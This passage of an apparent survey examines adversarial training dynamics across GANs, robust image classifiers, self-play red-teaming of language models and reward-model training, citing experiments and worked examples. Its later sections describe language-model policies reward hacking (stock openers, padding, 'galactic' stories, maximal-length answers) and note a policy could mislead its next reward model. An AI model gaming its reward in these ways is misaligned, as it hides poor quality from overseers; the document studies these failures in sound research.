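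The guarantee for average play does not extend to a handful of saved neural networks, so a designer who plans to draw from past measures has reason to be cautious. A new measure tested against a file of old exploits may be safer than a collection of old measures.

### Rotation or integration error

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations*, explain the instability of GANs differently. They argue that the continuous motion is surprisingly stable and that the instability comes from *integration error*, the difference between that motion and the finite steps a computer takes. They replaced ordinary gradient steps with Runge–Kutta methods, which combine slopes from several trial points to follow a curve more accurately. With a regularizer that limits integration error, these methods stabilized training and beat several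 strong alternatives on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The xy game supports part of this account, since its outward spiral comes entirely from integration error. With steps of 0.1, the standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method changes the distance from equilibrium by less than one part in 100,000 over 1,000 rounds. But the players still don't converge. Even an exact solver would circle the equilibrium forever, both in this game and in the Dirac-GAN without a penalty.

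For networks like those that Berard and colleagues measured, the two explanations are hard to separate. Suppose both players have a weak inward pull, with m = 0.1 as in the earlier example. The continuous motion converges however strong the rotation is, but making the rotation ten times as strong lowers the step-size limit for simultaneous updates from about 0.198 to about 0.002. Larger steps fail because of integration error, but that error matters so much because of the rotation.

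If the continuous motion already converges, a more accurate solver is a sufficient remedy. Otherwise, something has to add an inward pull. The success of Qin and colleagues does not fully settle which case is typical, because their regularizer may have supplied some of that pull.

### GANs after 2020

Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise over many steps, have since replaced GANs for most image generation. Some of these systems still use adversarial training. When developers *distill* a slow diffusion model into one that needs only a few steps, they often add a discriminator that pushes the fast model's images to look real. The discriminator provides only one of several training signals, so these systems are further from a pure two-player game than the early GANs were.

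GANs have become easier to train. *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018) proposed a *relativistic* loss, in which the discriminator judges whether a real example looks more realistic than a randomly chosen generated one. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) introduced R3GAN, which combines a regularized version of this loss with a modern network architecture. Training with the regularized loss provably converges when it starts near an equilibrium. This made many of the special tricks in earlier GANs unnecessary, and R3GAN performs about as well as the best models of similar size.

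Comparing real and generated examples would not by itself stop the Dirac-GAN from circling, because the real example always scores 0 and subtracting its score leaves the payoff unchanged. The regularization has to pull the parameters inward. A suitable penalty on the measure can remove much of the instability, so the frequent failures of early GANs are poor evidence that contests of this kind must be unstable.

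### The fixed reference

In a GAN, the real examples stay the same throughout training and the program labels each image as real or generated, so every new exploit enters the next round with the correct label. Most metric designers lack this advantage. A hospital regulator, for example, has to discover that a good score hides poor care before anyone can revise the target, and may never find out. GAN experiments leave out this search, so we can't learn from them how long an exploit would survive in a contest where nobody labels it.

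The reference examples can also change in other contests. An exam board might use last year's best essays as its standard, although their authors had already learned to please the examiners. Suppose the payoff is w(x − r), where r is the reference, and the designer pays a penalty of w²/2. If r stays at 0, the optimizer converges to 0. If r instead moves toward x at a rate equal to the gap between them, play from x = 1, w = 0 and r = 0 still converges, but x and r both end at 0.5. The measure has stopped changing and the optimizer matches the reference, but the reference has moved halfway to where the optimizer began.

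## Experiments on adversarial training

Adversarial training, like GAN training, starts from real examples, but each example needs a correct label, and the optimizer alters the examples instead of imitating them. An attacker changes the pixels of an image too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that a *classifier*, a program that sorts images into categories, mislabels it. The designer is whoever trains the classifier, the optimizer is the attacker, and an exploit is an altered image that the classifier mislabels (an *adversarial example*).

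Networks with ordinary training have almost no defense against adversarial attacks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* describes a network that classified 99.2 percent of handwritten digits correctly, but only 6.4 percent under a simple attack.

### Attack, retrain, repeat

If L is the classifier's loss on an image x with correct label y, the designer chooses parameters w to minimize the average over all images of

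max L(w, x + δ, y),

where the maximum is over every change δ that moves no pixel by more than ε. Training alternates between the two players. The attacker alters a batch of images to raise the current classifier's loss, and the designer then adjusts w so that the classifier does better on the altered images.

The usual attack is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. It starts from a random change, takes several small steps that raise the loss, and after each step pulls any pixel that has moved by more than ε back to that limit. The *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM, needs less computation because it takes a single step, which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

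In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker moved much faster than the classifier. It restarted against each new version of the classifier and took 40 steps per update on handwritten digits and 7 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Small updates to the classifier against a nearly optimal attack should lower the worst-case loss, and the loss on attacked training images did fall steadily. The final digit classifier was right 89.3 percent of the time under the strongest attack. The photograph classifier was right only 45.8 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent on unaltered images, so a contest can stabilize and still leave the designer with a poor result.

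This argument depends on the attacker finding nearly the worst change. The paper ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The altered images differed a good deal, but their losses were very similar. A much worse change could still exist where gradient steps rarely reach.

### A linear model that never settles

In Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, the designer makes complete revisions instead of small ones. Their classifier is linear. It gives each feature xᵢ a weight wᵢ, adds up the products, and predicts the label +1 or −1 from the sign of the total. The designer minimizes the average of

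max(0, 1 − yΣwᵢxᵢ) + (λ/2)Σwᵢ²,

where y is the correct label and λ sets the penalty on large weights.

Feature i has mean μᵢ in class +1 and −μᵢ in class −1, and the features are independent within each class. The attacker can shift each feature by up to ε. A feature is *non-robust* if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its correlation with the label.

Suppose μᵢ is 0.01, ε is 0.02 and the classifier gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker does the most damage by lowering the feature by 0.02 in class +1 and raising it by 0.02 in class −1. If the designer then retrains completely on the altered data, the feature's weight becomes negative.

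| Round | Current weight | Attacker's shift in class +1 | Average the designer sees in class +1 | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |
| 2 | Negative | +0.02 | 0.03 | Positive |
| 3 | Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |

Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on every non-robust feature either changes sign or goes to zero in each round. They also prove that the weights never converge if the data contain enough non-robust features, the penalty on large weights is strong enough, and ε is more than twice the average of each such feature.

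This is a true cycle. The strongest attack depends only on the signs of the weights, and exactly one classifier is best against each attack. There are finitely many sign patterns, so play must eventually return to an earlier one and repeat from there.

### An equilibrium with a weaker attack

The game nevertheless has an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. The attacker shifts each non-robust feature just far enough to make its average zero in both classes, which takes 0.01 in the example instead of the full 0.02. The feature is then useless to the designer, who gives it no weight. The attacker can't gain by shifting it further, because a feature with no weight has no effect. The attacker still shifts robust features by the full ε.

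The strongest attack can't play this role because a full shift would give the feature an average of −0.01 in class +1, which the designer could use by making the weight negative. The optimizer's equilibrium strategy in the two-check game also mostly used the weaker exploit.

Balcan and colleagues prove that all equilibria have the same classifier, which gives zero weight to every non-robust feature. The attack can differ between equilibria, because some examples are so far on the correct side of the boundary that no permitted shift causes any loss. The usual convergence theorems don't apply to this game, because its payoff is convex in the attacker's shifts instead of concave.

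The designer can reach the equilibrium classifier by minimizing the worst-case loss directly. The strongest attack on a linear classifier has a simple formula, and substituting it turns the first term of the loss into

max(0, 1 − yΣwᵢxᵢ + εΣ|wᵢ|).

A weight on a non-robust feature raises the classifier's average score by at most |μᵢ| times the weight's size, but the adversary lowers the score by ε times that size, so the weight never gives a net gain.

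### Complete revisions against small steps

Balcan and colleagues compared alternating training with direct minimization on synthetic data with one strong feature, which matched the label 70 percent of the time, and 2,000 weak features with μ = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. They set ε to 0.02. Alternating training scored 100 percent accuracy on unaltered data but 0 percent *robust accuracy*, the share of examples that the classifier gets right whatever the attacker does. Direct minimization scored 70 percent on both.

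The weak features explain the difference. In class +1 their sum averages 20, with a standard deviation of about 0.45, so together they identify the label almost perfectly. But an attacker who lowers each by 0.02 moves the average sum from 20 to −20. Direct minimization relies on the strong feature, which is right only 70 percent of the time but which the attacker can barely change.

A second experiment trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with five gradient steps per round. With ε at 64/255 of the brightness range, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 20 percent under alternating training and 80 percent under direct minimization. The weights also changed almost three times as much per round under alternating training. At 96/255, robust accuracy was 0 percent under alternating training and about 50 percent under direct minimization. Both methods failed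 completely at 128/255, where the attacker can turn any image into a uniform gray.

With one gradient step per round instead of five, alternating training and direct minimization did about equally well. A second step lowered the robust accuracy of alternating training by about 10 percentage points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20. Direct minimization improved slightly with more steps.

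With one step, the two methods make essentially the same calculation by Danskin's theorem, though Balcan and colleagues call the result surprising. From the second step on, the alternating designer corrects for an outdated attack.

This probably explains why neural network training doesn't show the same violent alternation, since it normally computes a new attack for every small update. An organization that redesigns a test from scratch after each round of gaming is more like the designer who retrains completely. The comparison is rough, because real measures are rarely linear and nobody has a formula for the worst way to game them.

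### Two failures that are not cycles

Adversarial training of neural networks can also go wrong in two ways that are easy to mistake for cycling. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes one of them, in which the classifier becomes less robust on new images while it continues to improve on attacked training images. On CIFAR-10, the error on new images under attack reached a low of 43.2 percent soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4 percent by the end of training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it rose from 62.7 to 85.5 percent.

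This is *robust overfitting*, in which the classifier keeps improving against the attacker on the training images, but the gains don't carry over to other images. Because the classifier keeps improving on the training images, the two players are not cycling. Rice and colleagues found that stopping training early matched nearly all the improvements claimed for newer training methods. Other standard remedies, used alone, did no better, except that extra unlabeled data sometimes produced a better classifier at particular points in training.

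*Catastrophic overfitting*, which occurs when training uses a weak attack such as FGSM, is much more sudden. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that accuracy under the stronger PGD attack could abruptly fall to zero. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which accuracy under PGD collapsed around the thirteenth pass through the data, just as accuracy under FGSM jumped.

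According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), the network learns to make its gradient useless for finding adversarial examples. FGSM computes that gradient only once, so it fails to find adversarial examples even though they still exist.

This is Goodhart's law with the roles reversed. The weak attack serves as a measure of robustness, and the classifier learns to do well on it without becoming robust. A designer who tests a new metric against a single program built to game it runs the same risk.

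A small change to the attack can prevent the collapse. This table shows results from Wong and colleagues on CIFAR-10, for attacks that change each pixel by at most 8/255.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0% |
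| PGD with seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The random start makes the attacks more varied, but a step of 16/255 is large enough to push almost every pixel to the limit again, which removes most of that variety. Ordinary accuracy can't be used to detect the collapse, since it is highest in the two runs that collapsed. Collapse is still a problem, and *SORA* (2026) still uses plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether newer methods avoid it.

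To tell these failures apart, the designer has to look at more than the final robust accuracy.

| Failure | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling under complete retraining | Weights reverse from round to round | Smaller steps, or direct minimization of the worst-case loss |
| Robust overfitting | Robust error rises on new images but falls on training images | Stop early |
| Catastrophic overfitting | Accuracy collapses under strong attacks but rises under the training attack | More varied attacks, and regular tests against a stronger one |

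### Randomized classifiers

The equilibrium in Balcan and colleagues' model is fragile, because the attacker must keep altering features that the classifier ignores. If altering them carried any penalty, the attacker would leave them alone. The features would then be informative again, the designer would give them weight, and the attacks would resume.

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in problems with two classes, no equilibrium exists in which the classifier and the attacker are both deterministic if the attacker faces a small penalty, either for each example altered or for the size of the change. It also proves that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case.

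The reason is the same as in the two-check game. Suppose one small change to an image fools classifier 1, another fools classifier 2, and no permitted change fools both. An attacker can always fool either classifier when it is used alone, but if the designer picks between them with a coin toss the attacker can't see, the image is classified correctly half the time.

Pinot and colleagues built such a mixture by adding a classifier in a single boosting step. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 55 percent under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42 percent for ordinary adversarial training. Under a second type of attack, the figures were 53 and 35 percent. These accuracies could be lower under stronger attacks than those available in 2020, and adaptive attacks had already defeated several earlier defenses that combined classifiers by voting.

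The attacker must also have few chances to retry. If the designer tosses a new coin for each submission, an attacker who submits the same altered image five times has about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that when both the designer and the attacker may randomize, their best guarantees are equal. Pairs of mixed strategies arbitrarily close to equilibrium therefore always exist, although finding them may be hard. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) makes the problem manageable by listing known attacks and defenses in a finite table and solving the resulting game by linear programming. The solution gives no guarantee against attacks that are not in the table.

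### Separate objectives for the two players

The attacker and the designer have exactly opposite interests if they care only about how many images the classifier gets wrong. But that number jumps when a predicted label changes and is flat otherwise, so it has no useful gradient. Adversarial training therefore uses a smooth substitute, usually the *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label.

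Robey and colleagues argue that substituting a smooth loss for the error suits only the designer. A suitable smooth loss is an upper bound on the error, so making the loss small also makes the error small. But raising the loss doesn't necessarily raise the error, which is what the attacker needs to do.

Suppose there are ten possible labels, and the attacker has two permitted changes to choose from.

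| | Probability of the correct label | Highest probability of a wrong label | Cross-entropy | Does the attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | No |
| Change B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Yes |

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy chooses change A, which greatly lowers the classifier's confidence but doesn't cause an error. Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximize the *margin*, which is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. The margin is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Their algorithm searches for the best change toward each wrong label separately and uses the one that gives the largest margin. The designer still minimizes cross-entropy.

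On CIFAR-10, this attack matched AutoAttack, a much more complicated standard test. Classifiers trained against this attack did not show robust overfitting, but at their best they were only about as robust as those from ordinary adversarial training. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from giving the attacker the wrong objective. If they are right, it isn't simply a result of having too few training images.

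This formulation keeps the players' real interests opposed but changes the gradients they follow while learning. A theorem about zero-sum learning could therefore describe the contest over errors correctly and still fail to predict how training proceeds.

### Language models that attack and defend

Developers now use similar contests to make language models safer. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains a single model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites requests to provoke either an unsafe answer or a needless refusal, the defender answers them, and a separate judge model scores the result.

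Their main theorem is that at equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every possible prompt. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. The defender could refuse everything, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would gain by sending that prompt every time, so the two strategies would not be in equilibrium.

The theorem doesn't prove that training ever reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the judge. The actual training also adds rewards for things like correct formatting, so it isn't exactly zero-sum.

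Training both roles still had practical benefits. Against a fixed defender, the attacker came to rely on one tactic for 86.3 percent of its attacks. When the defender kept learning, no tactic exceeded 30 percent, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6 instead of 1.9. The attacks were also 17.8 percent more varied, as measured by similarity in meaning. This is what one would expect if there is a single best response to a fixed defender but not to a changing one.

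The defenders improved too. On one set of adversarial requests, attacks on a version of the open model Qwen2.5 succeeded 74 percent of the time before training and 37 percent after. Training the defender alone on a fixed set of attacks lowered the rate only to 51 percent. Liu and colleagues also found improvements with judges not used in training, so the gains were not specific to one judge.

Attacks can still become less varied when the attacker and defender both learn. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) updated separate attacker and defender models in turn, and the attacks lost variety as training went on. Two recent techniques for preventing this did not help. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's attacker against a population of defenders that were also learning, after preliminary runs with a single defender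 had often produced a narrow class of attacks.

Varied attacks could come from a cycle, drift or a stable mixture. Liu and colleagues' training curves show that the defender improves steadily as the attacker's success declines, but we can't tell from a success rate alone whether old attacks are coming back.

Wallace and colleagues provide a more direct test by setting attackers from different stages of training against earlier and later defenders. On a task about following the right instructions, later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders. This is evidence of progress, because in a simple cycle some later attackers would do worse than their predecessors against certain defenders. But the test covers only one kind of task, and it measures the attackers' strength, not whether particular attacks disappeared and returned.

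## Experiments on reward models and rubrics revised during training

Language models produce more answers during training than people can score, so a reward model scores most of them. The language model in training, called the *policy*, is the optimizer. A round of training has three steps.

1. The policy writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts, and judges pick the better answer in each pair.
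2. Developers fit the reward model to these choices, usually under the Bradley–Terry assumption.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as.

If the third step goes on for long, the scores keep rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then falls. By then the policy's answers differ considerably from those in the first step, so the reward model was trained on little data like them. Developers can then collect new judgments on the latest answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again.

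### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran this loop for four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human judges, and its scores also served as the measure of true quality. The policy trained only against smaller reward models, with 70 or 160 million parameters, that had learned from the judge's choices. Each round added judgments on 1,000 prompts, followed by 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

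In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. When every round restarted the policy from that point, quality no longer collapsed at the same distance by the fourth round. The gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's narrowed each round, mostly in the first three, and a small gap remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of carrying judgments and reward models over from one round to the next. Training each reward model on the judgments from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest judgments, or a sample from all rounds that kept the total constant, did worse. Keeping old reward models was less useful. With the smaller reward models, averaging either the scores or the parameters of all past models did no better than using the newest one. With the larger ones, combining scores worked better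 and came close to keeping all the data. As in the GAN experiments, keeping old examples seems safer than keeping old measures.

The policy's starting point mattered just as much. Resetting the policy to the original model before each round was the most robust choice. A policy that continued from the previous round exploited the reward model again in the second round and never recovered, with average quality no better than zero in the third and fourth. Its answers had become so uniform that it had little variety to learn from. Starting partway between the old starting point and the trained policy helped on average, but not in the runs that had gone worst.

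When the policy restarted each round, quality tended to improve from one round to the next, which doesn't look like the cycle that patching produces in the two-check game, where the damage alternates between rounds. A reward model that has learned from every earlier round can in principle score all the old exploits correctly at once, like a designer who can run every check together. But Wolf and colleagues measured scores, not particular exploits, so an old one could have returned unnoticed.

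They also explain why the loop need not settle. A reward model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the answers it leads the policy to give would produce the same reward model. A theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to such a point if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only a little. Reinforcement learning often breaks this last condition. For example, if the policy chooses x between −1 and 1 to maximize wx, changing w from 0.01 to −0.01 moves the best response from 1 to −1. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model would reduce such jumps, but it would also limit how much the policy could improve.

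### Updating the reward model at every step

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models on math problems and updated the reward model after every batch of answers. The reward model was given the correct final answer to each problem and trained to classify whether the policy's solution agreed with it.

Each update used one right and one wrong solution to the same problem. A simple program selected the right solution by extracting and comparing final answers. This program misses many correct solutions because it can't parse unusual formats, but it rarely accepts a wrong one. In a preliminary test, it accepted 345 of the 549 correct solutions and 15 incorrect ones. A language model then produced the wrong solution by altering the right one to reach a false result.

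The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five sets of math problems.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Answer-checking program alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Reward model updated with the policy | 58.0 | 42.7 |

Training against the fixed reward model left both policies much worse at math than before. In the Qwen run, accuracy collapsed at around step 120, just as the reward model began giving nearly every solution full marks. With continuous updates to the reward model, the average reward stayed near one half and accuracy kept improving.

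The updates hardly changed the reward model's accuracy on a standard test, which stayed within half a percentage point of 89.7 percent throughout training. Such a test is therefore a poor measure of whether a policy can exploit a reward model, because it contains typical solutions, whereas training pushes a policy toward unusual ones that score well.

This experiment is the closest in this section to a GAN. The revisions are small and frequent, and an outside checking program supplies reliable labels. The main limit on the result is that the program alone did almost as well, and most tasks that need a reward model have no such program. Hong and colleagues didn't record which exploits the policy tried. The wrong solutions used in training were altered copies of right ones, so the reward model never trained directly on the exploits that had fooled it.

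### How the policy shapes its next reward model

Gauthier and colleagues derive what an ordinary policy ignores when it treats the reward model as fixed, although its own answers become the training data for the next one. Let θ be the policy's parameters and w the reward model's. Let J(θ, w) be the policy's average score minus its penalty, and let w*(θ) be the reward model that results from retraining on the answers of policy θ. A policy that took the retraining into account would maximize J(θ, w*(θ)). By the chain rule, the slope of this objective is

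∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂w) × (dw*/dθ).

Ordinary training follows only ∂J/∂θ. Gauthier and colleagues call the rest the *parameter-steering* term. Retraining minimizes the reward model's error L(θ, w), so the slope ∂L/∂w is zero at w*(θ) for every θ. Differentiating this condition with respect to θ gives

dw*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂w∂θ) / (∂²L/∂w²).

With many parameters, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of a matrix.

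A small example shows what can go wrong without this term. Let x be the length of an answer and V(x) = 2x − x² its true value, so the best length is 1, with a value of 1. The reward model can only give a score of wx, so it cannot represent a best length. The policy incurs a small penalty of 0.05x² for long answers. Retraining on an answer of length x makes the answer's score match its true value, so w = V(x)/x = 2 − x.

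A policy that takes small steps and treats w as fixed follows the slope w − 0.1x. It starts with short answers, passes the best length, and stops where 2 − x = 0.1x, at x ≈ 1.82. The true value there is only 0.33. The reward model scores this answer correctly but would score a longer one higher. Including the steering term, x × dw*/dx = −x, changes the slope to 2 − 2.1x, and the policy stops at x ≈ 0.95, where the true value is 0.998.

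The loop in this example settles without cycling, but on answers that are too long. Gauthier and colleagues call this kind of failure *alignment collapse*. The policy moves toward answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers may correct their scores while leaving or creating errors in the scores of similar answers. In the example, once the answers are longer than 1, every retraining uses an answer that is already too long. The policy never produces evidence that a shorter answer would be better, so the reward model can't learn this from retraining.

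A more flexible reward model with a longer memory would avoid this. If the score could also include a multiple of x², two past answers of different lengths would be enough to recover V exactly. Simulations by Gauthier and colleagues support this. With a small neural network as the reward model, the policy first approached the best behavior and then drifted away from it. Widening the network's two layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. With the small network, keeping the last 500 examples instead of the last one did not reliably help, but keeping the full history brought the policy close to the best behavior. Wolf and colleagues also found that keeping all the data helped.

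The other remedy is to add an estimate of the steering term to the policy's reward. In its simplest form, the correction lowers the reward for answers that the reward model currently overrates and raises it for those it underrates. This requires the true value of each answer, which developers don't have. Gauthier and colleagues therefore estimate it from the reward model's last change. If Mₜ is the current score of an answer and Mₜ₋₁ the score under the previous reward model, the policy maximizes

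Mₜ + γ(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁),

where γ sets the strength of the correction. An answer whose score has just fallen is probably still overrated. With γ = 1, this is the same kind of forecast that optimistic gradient steps use, though here only the policy makes it.

Tests with a language model of 1 billion parameters gave mixed support. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight answers to a prompt and was trained on the one with the highest corrected score. Another language model then compared the trained policies on 817 questions that test truthfulness. It rated the policy whose correction used true values better than the ordinary policy on 440 questions and worse on 256, with 121 ties. The policy whose correction was estimated from past scores was rated better than the ordinary policy on only 242 questions and worse on 201, with 374 ties. The larger margin is not a fair measure of foresight,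 because the true values helped select each answer for that policy but not for the ordinary one.

The exact steering term pushes the policy toward whatever raises its own score after retraining. A higher score means better answers only if the retrained reward model is accurate, on average, about the answers the policy then gives. Otherwise, a policy with foresight could gain by writing answers that mislead the next reward model. The derivation also assumes that the reward model's error always curves upward in w, which was false at all 81 points where Gauthier and colleagues checked it in a neural network.

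### Penalties written during training

A list of named exploits makes it easier to see whether old ones return. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) kept such a list in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* while training a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps. The policy replied to people seeking counseling in one task and wrote short stories in another. The reward model stayed fixed, but the designer could add penalties to it.

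Every five steps, a separate language model read 32 recent answers with their scores and looked for recurring flaws that seemed to raise the reward model's scores. Each time, it could add one penalty to a list. A judge model then checked every answer against the list and subtracted half a point for each penalty that applied. A penalty left the list when no answer in a sampled batch triggered it.

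Outside benchmarks measured the quality of the answers. In this table, "late" is the average over steps 150 to 200.

| Task | Reward model alone, peak | Reward model alone, late | With penalties, peak | With penalties, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling (scale of 1 to 6) | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories (scale of 0 to 100) | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the policy settled into a few repeated patterns. By the end, about 60 percent of its counseling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

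With penalties, new exploits kept appearing, but quality stayed close to its peak. The counseling list gained 11 penalties in the first 100 steps and 9 in the next 100, while the story list gained 11 and then 4. Several of the later counseling penalties targeted rarer habits that vanished within a few steps. This is the milder kind of drift, in which later exploits are rarer than early ones, and the designer could apply every penalty at once.

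None of the 20 counseling penalties returned after leaving the list. Of the 15 story penalties, only the one against excessive length did, entering at step 25 and again at step 45. But two things limit what can be concluded from this. The most common habits, such as asking several questions at once, continued at a low rate and their penalties stayed in force, so there was no return to observe. Several of the rare habits got their penalties only after step 150, leaving fewer than 50 steps in which they could return.

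Some habits may also have returned under other names. Five of the counseling penalties, added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, concern explanations that the patient did not ask for, such as why a technique works or why a symptom matters. A filter was supposed to reject any new penalty that an active one already covered. Either the earlier penalties had left the list by then, or the filter classified the new ones as different for reasons that are hard to see in the descriptions. Whether this counts as drift or as one exploit returning repeatedly depends on how finely the observer categorizes behavior.

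### Retraining on known exploits

With a list of exploits, researchers can also test patching directly. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new training pairs from answers in the counseling run. In each pair, the preferred answer had a high score and triggered no penalties, while the rejected answer triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples, retrained the reward model, and trained a new policy against it.

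The new policy exploited the retrained reward model too. As before, the policy's quality rose and then fell while its scores kept climbing. Retraining also barely changed the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences, which was 78.6 percent compared with 78.5 before.

When Baldo and colleagues ran the penalty method with the new reward model, it produced 15 penalties, most of them different from the earlier ones. Asking several questions at once appeared on both lists, even though the retraining had targeted it. Many of the earlier penalties concerned padding, but one of the new ones concerned almost the opposite exploit, curt replies such as "Night." that ended a conversation without any warmth. This could be an overcorrection, as in the nail factory.

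One retraining is not enough to distinguish drift from a cycle. If a third reward model had learned to reject curt replies, padding might have returned. It also might not have, because the pairs about padding would still have been in that model's training data.

### Random subsets of a rubric

Some developers replace the reward model with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt, such as whether a medical answer mentions the right age range. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a reward that counts only a random subset of these criteria, redrawn for each prompt at every step. The policy writes its answers without knowing which criteria were drawn, and a mixed strategy needs this kind of concealment.

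They trained policies of three sizes on medical and science questions. A weaker judge model provided the rewards, and every 20 steps a stronger one graded answers to a separate set of questions. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest policy on science questions, in percent.

| Criteria dropped at each step | Peak score | Fall from peak by step 600 | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
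|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 21.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30 percent | 69.4 | 18.0 | 56.8 |
| About 50 percent | 69.8 | 16.4 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On medical questions the effect was smaller, with late averages of 28.2, 29.2 and 30.1 percent. Dropping about 60 percent of the criteria did slightly worse there than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. Giving more weight to the criteria on which the policy's answers differed most also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

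Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because if three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of being left out, all three are absent only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and policy size.

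These experiments only partly test randomized measures, because they drop every criterion with roughly the same probability, however easy it is to exploit. An equilibrium mix would instead put more weight on the criteria that guard against the worst exploits, as it does on check A in the two-check game. No random draw of criteria can help against a fault that none of them cover.

Random dropping also leaves the policy's incentives almost unchanged on average. If the reward keeps each criterion with probability 1 − f, an answer's expected lead over the others for the same prompt is (1 − f) times its lead under the full rubric. The training method rescales the rewards for each prompt, so this factor makes no difference. However, dropping does change how much the lead varies from draw to draw. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on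 each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, both have an expected lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second.

Exploits that depend on one criterion therefore give the policy a less reliable signal than broad improvements do. Yang and colleagues offer this as a motivation, not a proven mechanism. If this is right, the benefit comes from how the policy learns, whereas a designer's equilibrium mix works by lowering the reward for exploits. A policy trained for long enough could still end up with the same exploits as under the full rubric. The advantage persisted when they extended training to two full passes through the data, but nearly all their results come from single runs.

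The exploits were mostly stable. Without dropping, answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all the late answers to science questions reached the maximum length. With dropping, the answers stayed more varied. Yang and colleagues did not track whether particular habits disappeared and later returned.

### Model size and simulated judges

In most of these experiments, a program also provided the measure of true quality.

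| Experiment | Parameters of the policy | Measure of true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | 410 million | A larger reward model |
| Hong and colleagues | 1 to 1.5 billion | Correct answers to math problems |
| Gauthier and colleagues, language-model test | 1 billion | In training, how probable the original model found an answer; afterwards, another language model |
| Baldo and colleagues | 35 billion | Language models that graded conversations and stories |
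| Yang and colleagues | 1.7 to 8 billion | A stronger language model |

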